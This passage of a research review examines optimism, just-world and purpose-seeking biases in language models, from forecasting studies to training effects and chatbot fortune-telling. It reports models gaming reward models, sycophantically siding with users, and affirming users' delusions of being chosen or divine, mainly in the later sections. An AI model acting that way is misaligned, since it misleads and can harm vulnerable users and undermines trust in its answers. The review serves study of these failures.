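The inflation may arise because each question names one outcome and asks for a short reason, which may lead a model to think mainly of reasons to expect that outcome. Cho and Koshiyama found no inflation in 15 control questions that stated the odds or made them easy to calculate, such as one about the chance of getting into a course that accepts 25% of applicants. The models can evidently give consistent probabilities when they have a number to start from.

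### A warning about optimism

Cho and Koshiyama also told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compared this fall of 3.5 with the model's score of +10.0 and concluded that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

The comparison mixes two measures. If the average covers the answers about both success and failure, a fall of 3.5 points in each would lower the score by 7 points, well over a third. More seriously, the result can't show whether the model's optimism resists correction. A model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates for success and raise its estimates for failure, and if it changed both by five points, the score would stay the same.

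The same formula is also a problem in a smaller test of advice. Seven models separately rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, such as cooking guests an ambitious recipe or a simpler one. Six models had negative scores, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, and Cho and Koshiyama interpret these as caution. But −69.6 means that Llama's two ratings added up to only about 30 out of a possible 200, so it rated both options low, which doesn't show that it preferred the safer one.

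### Base models and post-trained models

To find out whether post-training affects the score, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
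| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. This is good evidence that post-training changes how models assign probabilities, and that the direction of the change depends on the developer's methods. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's training rewards truthfulness more and Llama's rewards helpfulness more.

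They describe the changes as shifts in optimism, but the combined score shows only whether the sum of the two estimates rose or fell. Post-training also did not consistently make the estimates more coherent. The score moved closer to zero in five pairs and further from it in six.

Some of the base models' results are unreliable. Mistral's base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and the two Llama 3.1 base models did so about 60% of the time. As in Raimondi and colleagues' experiment on side effects, the base models may also just have produced plausible numbers.

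### Predicting harm in conversations

Researchers can measure optimism more directly when they know the outcome. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*, tested whether models too often predict that online discussions will end peacefully. They gave five open models the beginnings of 200 discussions between Wikipedia editors and 200 from a Reddit debating forum. Half of each set ended in a personal attack, and the models had to predict whether each discussion would.

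Their measure of bias is the average of the prediction minus the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and no attack as 0. If a model predicts 60 attacks in 200 discussions and there were 100, its bias is (60 − 100) / 200 = −0.20. Unlike the OptimismBench score, this measure shows whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low, because it compares them with real outcomes.

Sicilia and Alikhani conclude that language models are biased against predicting harm. Their detailed results are more mixed. They report each model's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines how many attacks the model caught with how many of its warnings were right. Together, the two figures give the approximate number of attacks that each model predicted:

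| Model | Wikipedia: attacks predicted (true number 100) | Reddit: attacks predicted (true number 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 111 | 182 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90 | 165 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 78 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28 | 82 |
| Qwen2 72B | 23 | 41 |

The Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen models predicted too few attacks on Reddit and far too few on Wikipedia. But both Llama models predicted far too many on Reddit. So even in 2024, only some language models were biased against predicting harm.

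Models may also underpredict personal attacks because most online discussions don't end in one. A model that assumed the usual rate would predict too few attacks in a test where half the discussions ended in one. Sicilia and Alikhani suspect that post-training may play a part, since a model trained to avoid causing harm might also avoid predicting it. They note that the bias could equally come from the pretraining text.

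Some models were more accurate when they rated the likelihood of an attack from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. Mixtral's accuracy rose the most, by about five percentage points. The researchers also used 50 discussions with known outcomes to rescale these ratings, which can correct a consistent tendency to rate the likelihood too high or too low.

No later study appears to have repeated this test with current models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which examines models as risk estimators, cites a 2024 experiment that found a positive bias in models' ratings of future scenarios. Neither experiment varied whether the people involved deserved a good or bad outcome.

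### Why past events can make misleading tests

Forecasts are easy to check when the events have already happened, but a model may have learned the outcome in training and may use it without mentioning it. In tests of hindsight bias, by contrast, the question reveals the outcome.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested 15 models for this problem with 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy, starting in 2005. Each snapshot contained only figures that were public at the time. The models had to propose hypotheses about where the market was heading. Jia presented the figures in four ways:

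- with the date and other context
- with the date only
- with no date or identifying context
- with a false date, 66 months away from the real one.

Jia gave a model the same economic figures with and without the date. For each version, Jia calculated how much more often the model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, than in 36 calm months. If adding the date widened this gap, the model was using what it knew about the period.

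The date widened the gap in all six models from the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025. It had no clear effect in the three older models for which Jia could measure it. In one small Qwen3.6 model, it widened the gap by 23.7 percentage points.

When Jia labelled figures from another time with a crisis date, many models still predicted a fall. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the real ones. The model's predictions depended more on what it had learned about the date than on the figures it was given.

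A test of optimism that uses past events could also go wrong if the model remembers what happened. A model that predicts disaster for October 2008 may seem to judge risk soberly when it is only recalling the crash. If an experimenter used real start-ups, a model might recognise the successful ones because people have written more about them. It could then appear well informed or too hopeful, depending on which start-ups the experimenter chose.

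Removing names and dates helps, but a model may still recognise the case from other details. In GPT-5.4-mini, the additional context had a larger effect than the date. Using only recent events is safer, provided the experimenter checks when each model's knowledge ends. Jia found that this cutoff ranged from December 2023 to October 2025 and was as much as eight months earlier than the developer's published date.

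Memory is less of a concern for the results on personal attacks, although the discussions were several years old. The models' average accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 65.3%, and guessing would give 50%, so they can't have recalled many of the endings. ForecastBench avoids the problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

### Estimates of risk from AI

An optimistic model might also underestimate large dangers, including those that AI creates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts, with those of nine cybersecurity experts. The scenario was a criminal group that uses AI to attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

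The estimates covered the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70% lower than theirs. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as large as Claude's.

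The gap became so wide because the estimates are multiplied together. The expected damage is the number of attackers times the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. If a model's estimate of the chance of success matches the experts' but the other three estimates are each half as large, its total is one-eighth of theirs (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125).

These lower figures are weak evidence of optimism. An optimistic model should also have underestimated the attackers' chance of success, but the model's probability estimates agreed with the experts'. Nobody knows the true risk, so the experts may have been too pessimistic. Nine of the 43 experts Murray and colleagues approached took part, and a few very high estimates can considerably raise the average of such a small group.

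Claude's estimates in the five roles also agreed with each other more than the experts' did, and had narrower ranges of uncertainty. That could be overconfidence. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* that five older models overestimated their chance of being right on reasoning problems by 20% to 60%, compared with 4% for people. A model with this fault could be as overconfident in predicting that a business will fail as in predicting that it will succeed.

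Language models agree closely on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers surveyed on the same question disagreed far more. Additional reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

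The models could agree on an inaccurate figure because they learned from much of the same text, which probably includes well-known estimates of this risk. Their 241 answers are therefore far from independent. An answer of 10% would be too optimistic if the true risk were 30% and too pessimistic if it were 1%, and no published study appears to show directly whether models overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks.

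### The missing test: a kind founder and a cruel one

None of these experiments tests whether models expect good people to do better than bad people. To find out, an experimenter could describe the same venture twice and change only the founder's character.

Suppose a woman is about to open an online shop that sells old maps. Both versions give her the same savings, experience, prices and number of interested customers. In one, she visits a lonely neighbour every week. In the other, she plays cruel tricks on him. She works alone, and her customers will never meet her or hear about the neighbour. The model estimates the chances of success and failure in separate conversations, as in OptimismBench, but the experimenter analyses the answers differently:

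t = (s⁺ − s⁻) / 2

effect of character = t(kind) − t(cruel)

In the earlier notation, t equals p + b − 50. The inflation, a, now cancels out. The true chance of success, p, is still unknown, but it should be the same in both versions, so it disappears when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. Only the difference in how far the model favours success remains. With invented answers, the calculation looks like this:

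| Founder | Success | Failure | OptimismBench score | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 62% | 45% | +7 | 8.5 |
| Cruel | 54% | 53% | +7 | 0.5 |

The effect of the neighbour's character is 8.5 − 0.5 = 8 percentage points, although the OptimismBench scores are identical. A third version with no description of the neighbour would show whether the model raises the probability for a kind neighbour, lowers it for a cruel one, or does both.

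Models respond strongly enough to small details for such a test to be practical. When Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario, the difference between the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A change was reasonable there because the added sentences contained relevant evidence, such as whether a student had already solved several practice questions, but the sentence about the neighbour should make little or no difference.

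Better odds for the kind founder would be consistent with just-world belief, but the model could also have inferred that a kind person is more reliable or more polite to customers. A second scenario could rule this out by making success depend on something that character cannot influence, such as whether hail destroys a farmer's crop this week. If the model assigned a higher probability of hail to a cruel farmer's field than to a kind farmer's, practical advantages could not explain the difference. If its explanation also gave the cruelty as the cause of the hail, the forecast would be based on immanent justice.

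If the model gave the cruel founder better odds, that would be evidence against just-world belief. The model might do this because it associates ruthlessness with success in business. The hail case would show whether that was the reason, since ruthlessness has no effect on hail.

Even if character made no difference, the model's forecasts might be too optimistic for both founders. The experimenter could check this by comparing its forecasts for real ventures that began after its training data ended with how many of them succeeded. The model might also show no difference because it had detected the purpose of the test, so some versions should mention the neighbour in passing, among other details of the founder's life.

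The experimenter should ask the model for a probability rather than the rest of the story. Models' stories often end happily, so a model that gives a kind founder a happy ending may only be following the conventions of fiction.

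## How training produces these tendencies and what reduces them

A model's belief that things have a purpose, or that people get what they deserve, could come from happy endings in fiction, from the biases of the people who wrote its training text, or from learning to give comforting answers in post-training. No experiment has traced either belief to any of these sources, so the evidence comes from studies of other biases and from the stories that models write.

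### Copying people

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy what they read about people. They told the models that a country has two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one, but that people treat them differently, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies.

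When the certain sum was 10, equal to the lottery's expected value (its average payout), the model followed the human preference in 37.5% of runs, taking the certain sum if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. When the sum was only 5, half the lottery's expected value, this fell to 17.0%.

Preferring the popular currency can be sensible, since it may be easier to spend. In a second experiment, the models therefore read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice is no evidence about the currencies, because 12 is more than 11. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in every run GPT-4o inferred that people liked Tenits better. But the prompt still included a statement that people treat the currencies differently, and the models may have responded to that statement instead of misreading the choices.

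Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. The models decided whether to accept coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them a stated amount. They turned down more of these bets after reading that most people in an experiment had turned down such bets. Reading about an experiment with 43 participants influenced them as much as reading about one with 10,583.

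In the last experiment, the models read the abstract of a scientific review of loss aversion before deciding. One review reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains and presented this as a bias. After reading its abstract, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily, compared with 1.09 times when it had read nothing. After reading the abstract of another review, which reported a figure of 1.07 for people, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.04 times as heavily. The effect was much smaller in Qwen, whose figures were 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the other.

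Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. If so, decades of articles about people who blame victims could make models more likely to do the same, even though the articles describe blaming victims as a mistake. But Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using only the information in an abstract, which reported how people gamble. A model might reasonably take this as a request to gamble like those people.

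The experiments also involved no training, since all the material was in the prompt. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on articles that report victim blaming and another on articles that report none, then ask both copies about the driver and the falling tree.

### Learning from stories

Fairy tales and many films reward kind characters and punish cruel ones. A model trained on thousands of these stories might predict the same outcomes in real life, or it might only learn how stories usually go.

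In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared plots written by people with plots written by GPT-4. They collected summaries of recent films from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a new summary from each film's genre, opening situation and reworded title. Trained readers then classified 440 of the summaries by how the main character's fortunes change.

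| Course of the main character's fortunes | Human stories | GPT-4's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise and final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's plots had a character get into trouble and then out of it. This was also the most common human plot, so GPT-4 exaggerated an existing human preference. The comparison used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and no one appears to have repeated it with current models.

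Later studies have measured related features. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that relationships between characters were friendlier in models' science fiction than in people's. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in stories by eight models were more likely than those in human stories to reach a definite conclusion.

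None of these studies recorded whether characters deserved their endings. A story about a swindler who grows steadily richer counts as a gradual rise, so a preference for rising plots is not the same as a preference for just ones. Measuring a preference for just plots would require readers to rate each character's conduct as well as their fortunes.

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that models absorb roles from stories, such as the hero and the underdog, along with the habit of building tension and resolving it. They suggest that these patterns affect a model's replies even outside fiction, and increasingly so as a conversation gets longer. They reviewed other people's research and ran no experiments. They acknowledge two serious objections. Post-training changes models so much that it is hard to trace a habit back to stories, and models also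 learn from a great deal of technical and instructional text that has no plot.

A model that always writes happy endings might not predict them in real life, just as a novelist can reward every kind character without expecting the world to do the same. Nobody asked GPT-4 how likely the events in its plots would be in real life, so the results for its stories can't show whether its forecasts were too optimistic.

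Rigby and colleagues propose training one model on stories with classic plots and another on plain text of the same length, to see whether they behave differently on unrelated tasks. An experimenter could adapt this to just-world belief by training one copy of a model on stories in which kindness is rewarded and another on the same stories with the endings reversed. Both copies would then estimate the risk of hail for a kind farmer and a cruel one. If only the first copy expected more hail on the cruel farmer's field, the stories would have changed its expectations about the world.

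### Rewarding comforting answers

Post-training could produce a similar bias without any stories. Developers often collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

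If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is about 73%. The developers then have the language model write several answers to the same message and train it to give answers that score above the group's average more often, and the others less often.

Suppose a user asks why he lost his job, and raters slightly prefer the answer that it happened so that he could find something better. They may prefer it because it is kind, even if they don't believe it. The reward model learns this preference, and each round of training makes such answers a little more common.

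There is good evidence that this process can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward score rose throughout, but the model's result on a separate test of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. When they trained a model to write fiction the same way, nearly all its stories eventually contained the word "galactic".

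The same process could make happy endings more common if readers prefer them. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of ratings placed a model's story above a human one for enjoyment, though not necessarily because of its ending. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that reward models also tend to score model-written stories higher, even in pairs where the human story should score higher.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separates the influence of stories from that of rewards. It trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, with an automated judge rewarding the better arguments. The model's style became more prescriptive, almost as much with synthetic dilemmas as with ones from classic literature, so the change came mainly from the reward. After training, the model's verdicts were also more consistent when the order of the options changed, but the model was worse at interpreting fables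 and no less sycophantic on moral questions.

### What comparisons with base models can establish

If post-training creates a bias, the base model should lack it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared the base and post-trained versions of five small models. They gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, and counted how often the cue changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested.

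In four of the five families, the base model gave in no more than 4% as often as the post-trained one. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model gave in more often. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its training text and write some of it. That might explain the exception, but this comparison can't test it.

Gupta and colleagues could see when OLMo 2 became more easily swayed by the cue, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. Among questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, adding it changed 5.3% of answers in the base model and 57.7% after the first stage of post-training. In that stage, the model only learns to imitate example answers, and rewards come later. So rewarding agreeable answers can't have caused most of the increase in this model, although the examples themselves may have been agreeable.

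Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached seemingly the opposite conclusion. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's, and compared the resulting models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared examples, but the pattern was weak. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by examples scored 0.03.

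The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues tested whether post-training changes a model, whereas Itzhak and colleagues tested what best predicts the differences between models that have all had post-training. Itzhak and colleagues' figures also show large changes from post-training, including in belief bias, the tendency to accept or reject an argument because of how believable its conclusion is. On valid arguments, the original post-training moved T5's belief-bias score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. OLMo and T5 also have different network designs, so the influence that the researchers attribute to pretraining may come partly from the design.

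Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can therefore show that post-training changed the answers, but not which part of post-training changed them. The comparison also can't easily show whether the base model lacked the bias or just failed to express it, which was a problem for the results on side effects and on OptimismBench too. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by examining the base models' activations. After controlling for the content of the questions, they found that the activations barely distinguished prompts on which the post-trained model would follow the cue from prompts on which it wouldn't. This makes a hidden bias in the base models less likely, at least for these cues.

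Developers could test how rewards affect a model's belief in purpose by training two copies on the same example answers, then rewarding one for comforting answers and the other for accurate ones. They could then compare how the two copies explain why a woman missed her ferry.

### Hiding the biasing detail

Telling a person to ignore something rarely works, as research on hindsight bias has shown. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested a method that is available to language models but not to people, in which a model consults a copy of itself that has never seen the biasing detail. For the driver who cheated her brother, it would work like this:

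1. A charity gives the model the driver's full file, including the quarrel over the inheritance, and asks whether to pay for her treatment.
2. The model writes a new request that contains everything relevant but leaves out the quarrel.
3. It sends this request to a fresh copy of itself, which has no access to the original conversation.
4. The copy answers yes or no.
5. The first model reads this answer and makes the final decision, which may differ from the copy's.

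The quarrel can't affect the copy's answer if the new request contains no trace of it, but it can still affect the final decision if the first model overrules the copy.

Christian and Mazor tested the method on race and gender. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, varying the person's race and gender. For each decision, they measured the difference in log-odds between the model's answer and its answer to the same case without those details. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

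| Instruction to the model | Distance from blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a version without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Most instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but they also shifted the models' answers overall, often towards "yes". A large distance doesn't always mean a different decision. For example, a shift of 3.85 in log-odds takes a probability of 50% to 98%, but 99% only to 99.98%.

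When the models could read a blind copy's answer, they usually followed it. Their answers were then closer to the blind ones than they had been without any instruction, and no longer showed a significant bias for or against any group.

In this part of the experiment, however, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted requests themselves. When the models had to write them, they often did not. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when told to answer as if it did not know them. Qwen's requests often revealed the person's gender through pronouns. Developers who want reliable results should therefore automate the redaction or check it.

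The method worked less well against sycophancy. Christian and Mazor had the models judge 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, and varied which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 9.34 log-odds on average. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side by 5.94. When it was given a blind copy's answer, its bias towards the user was much smaller. Some bias remained because GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it did not (76%), which Christian and Mazor call "knowing sycophancy". The user's account may also have still influenced the model, which had read both sides and knew which was the user's.

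Newer models can also overcorrect when asked to ignore information. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and asked them to set the outcome aside. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave that outcome a slightly lower probability than they had before learning of it. Without the instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher. If the outcome is hidden from a model, the model doesn't have to guess how much to correct for it.

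### Asking for several estimates

Another idea is to ask a model for several estimates and average them, because averaging two guesses by the same person can improve accuracy. The benefit depends on the kind of error. If a model's estimates lean in one direction by b and also vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the average of n independent estimates is:

error² = b² + σ² / n

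Suppose a model overestimates a founder's chances by 8 points on average, and its answers vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. The typical error of a single estimate is √(64 + 36) = 10 points. Averaging five separate estimates reduces this only to √(64 + 7.2) ≈ 8.4 points, because averaging doesn't remove the 8-point overestimate. Averaging five estimates from one reply helps even less if each influences the next.

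Jhang asked for five estimates in one reply, each weighted by how likely the model rated it, and compared their weighted average with a single direct answer. Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, not all of them about this comparison, and 11 gave a reliable result. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b had information that an event had happened, its answer should have been close to 100%, but asking for five estimates moved it about 10 points further away. The same format moved Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer.

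A follow-up experiment suggests that some of the added error comes from asking the model for weights. Asking for them increased the error on probability problems by 2.75 points, whereas using the weights instead of a simple average changed the result by only 0.05 points. The order of the estimates may also affect the error. In a small pilot with four problems per format, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points with a direct answer, 19.3 with five free estimates, and 7.3 when the model gave its best estimate before listing five others in ascending order.

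### Which correction suits which tendency

Hiding a detail works only if there is a detail that should not count, and some of the tendencies in question have none.

| Tendency | What to hide | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias and hindsight bias | The outcome | Instructions that judge a decision by what was known when it was made |
| Letting character decide who gets help | The unrelated misdeed | Comparing answers with and without it |
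| Agreeing that an accident was a sign | The user's opinion | Asking the question neutrally |
| Illusion of causality | Nothing | Calculating the outcome's rate with and without the supposed cause |
| Excessive optimism | Nothing | Comparing past forecasts with results and adjusting new ones |
| Seeing purpose in events | Nothing | Asking what evidence there is that anyone intended the event |

When the outcome might reveal a real fault, such as a broken backup tool, a reviewer can judge the original decision without knowing the outcome and then examine the failure separately.

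Putting the question to a blind copy of the model, with some details removed, would probably not help when a user asks why her puppy ran away. The only details are the open door and the escape, and removing either would leave nothing to explain. The copy would also share the original model's habit of looking for lessons. A follow-up question may work better. Okumura found that a single sentence about causal relationships made models much more cautious about business data, but nobody appears to have tried this with questions about fate.

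Developers can also change the model itself. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern in each model's activations that accompanied following a misleading cue. Subtracting that pattern corrected 7% to 20% of the resulting errors while preserving at least 90% of the correct answers. The patterns differed between cues, so a correction for sycophancy might do little to reduce teleological reasoning.

Baldo and colleagues' method is easier to adapt. Every five training steps, a separate model read 32 of the trained model's replies and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could add one new habit to a list each time, and a judge then checked every reply against the list:

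reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

With these penalties, the counselling model finished at 3.80 on the separate test, compared with 3.37 without them. A developer could add a penalty for telling people, without evidence, that a misfortune happened for a reason. The penalty would need careful wording, because a judge that penalised every mention of purpose would also penalise correct answers about what kettles and hearts are for, or about a tree that someone sawed through deliberately. A developer could check for this with pairs of cases like the swallows' holes, where one version includes a warden who drilled them and the other doesn't.

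## Advice about why things happen

People ask chatbots why they fell ill, why someone they loved died, or why they keep seeing the same number. They may be asking what caused it, what purpose it serves, or whether it was deserved, and the wording often doesn't show which.

A man who keeps seeing 11:11 on his phone, for example, may want to know whether this is a coincidence or a message. Suppose he checks a 12-hour clock at 80 random moments between 7:30 a.m. and 11:30 p.m. The clock shows 11:11 for two of those 960 minutes, so he will see it an average of 80 × 2/960 ≈ 0.17 times a day, or about once every six days. If he also notices 1:11, 2:22, 3:33, 4:44 and 5:55, he will see about four such times a week. A chatbot could explain this to him, or it could tell him that the times are a message from the universe.

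Nobody appears to have collected models' answers to a standard set of questions about why things happen. The evidence comes from people who use chatbots to tell their fortunes, from conversations that went badly, and from a benchmark about religion.

### Fortune-telling with chatbots

In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 social media posts from RedNote and Weibo and interviewed 20 people who had asked chatbots to tell their fortunes. The most common topics in the posts were romance (27%) and careers (23%). Users often gave their time of birth and told the model to act as a master of a traditional system such as Bazi, which uses the time of birth to read a person's fate. Because users assigned this role, the answers don't show that a model would read fate from a time of birth without being asked.

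More of the posts expressed scepticism (36%) than strong trust (28%). One user found a lost ring in the kitchen sink after DeepSeek said it was near water, a description that fits most of the places where people take off a ring. Lin and colleagues attribute such successes partly to the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague statement as personally accurate although it would fit almost anyone.

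Seventeen of the 20 interviewees noticed that the chatbot adapted its answers to their tone and expectations. It complimented them or predicted setbacks soon followed by success, much like the plots GPT-4 wrote for Tian and colleagues. Two interviewees welcomed this because it gave them hope, while two others preferred a neutral tone because they found it more credible.

The effects on beliefs and decisions were modest. Seventeen interviewees rated their confidence about some future outcome, such as losing weight, before and after a reading. The average change was about 9.5 points out of 100, and five people's ratings did not change. There was no comparison group, so some of the change could be ordinary variation between two ratings of the same thing.

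Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's readings influenced the timing of decisions rather than their direction. One interviewee, who was strongly considering leaving a job, stayed after the chatbot advised against resigning in 2025. Another postponed a competition, and a third suspended some investments. Timing and direction are hard to separate in such cases, since someone who puts off resigning for a year has decided to keep the job for that year. But the advice to stay matched worries the first interviewee already had, so the chatbot may have had little influence on that decision.

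A second study, *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 23,000 posts and comments from RedNote and 32 interviews with users and professional diviners. Among commenters who took a clear position, more believed in the readings than not. They often said that a reading fitted their past or that later events had confirmed it. Some users tested a reading by repeating the question or asking a different chatbot. This is a weak test, because models trained on the same fortune-telling texts may agree for that reason alone.

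The diviners said chatbots lack the spiritual power that real divination requires. Li and colleagues attribute this view partly to the diviners' beliefs and partly to their interest in protecting their trade. They also cite earlier research in which some users kept adding context to their prompts until the model gave an answer they liked.

### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user becomes increasingly convinced of something false or wildly implausible over a long series of conversations with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines what chatbots contribute to these spirals, using 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and many participants came from a support group. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so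 their figures don't represent ordinary use.

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as express a user's suicidal thoughts or claim that the chatbot is sentient. A Gemini model scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, and the rest required at least 9.

One code covered messages in which the chatbot gave the user or the user's ideas historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, for example by portraying the user as chosen. Gemini applied this code to an average of 37.5% of the chatbot messages in each person's logs. The true figure is probably much lower. When human raters checked 20 messages, they confirmed only four of the 13 that Gemini had flagged. If the same share held throughout the logs, the rate would be about 12%. The three raters also found the code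 hard to apply, and they never all agreed that a message matched it.

A code for metaphysical themes, such as souls, astrology and awakening, was more reliable. Raters confirmed 13 of 14 flagged chatbot messages and 8 of 13 flagged user messages. These themes appeared in 41.7% of the chatbots' messages and 19.3% of the users'. Chatbots usually write longer messages than users, which makes any theme more likely to appear, so the difference doesn't prove that the chatbots introduced these themes.

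One participant first asked for career advice, but the later conversations were mainly about romance and spiritual life, with references to divinity. Another wrote as a prophet who would unite the world's religions, and tried to found a church. Telling people they are chosen implies that their lives have an assigned purpose, but not that they deserve their misfortunes, and it doesn't necessarily explain any particular event.

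Severe cases are rare in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million of users' conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The models found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300), for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up.

One cluster of severe cases involved users who believed they were prophets, divine beings or chosen ones. The chatbot affirmed these identities with words such as "CONFIRMED" and did not suggest professional help. The 0.076% rate covers all severe cases, including stories of persecution, so the rate for spiritual identities alone is lower. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 severe cases a day.

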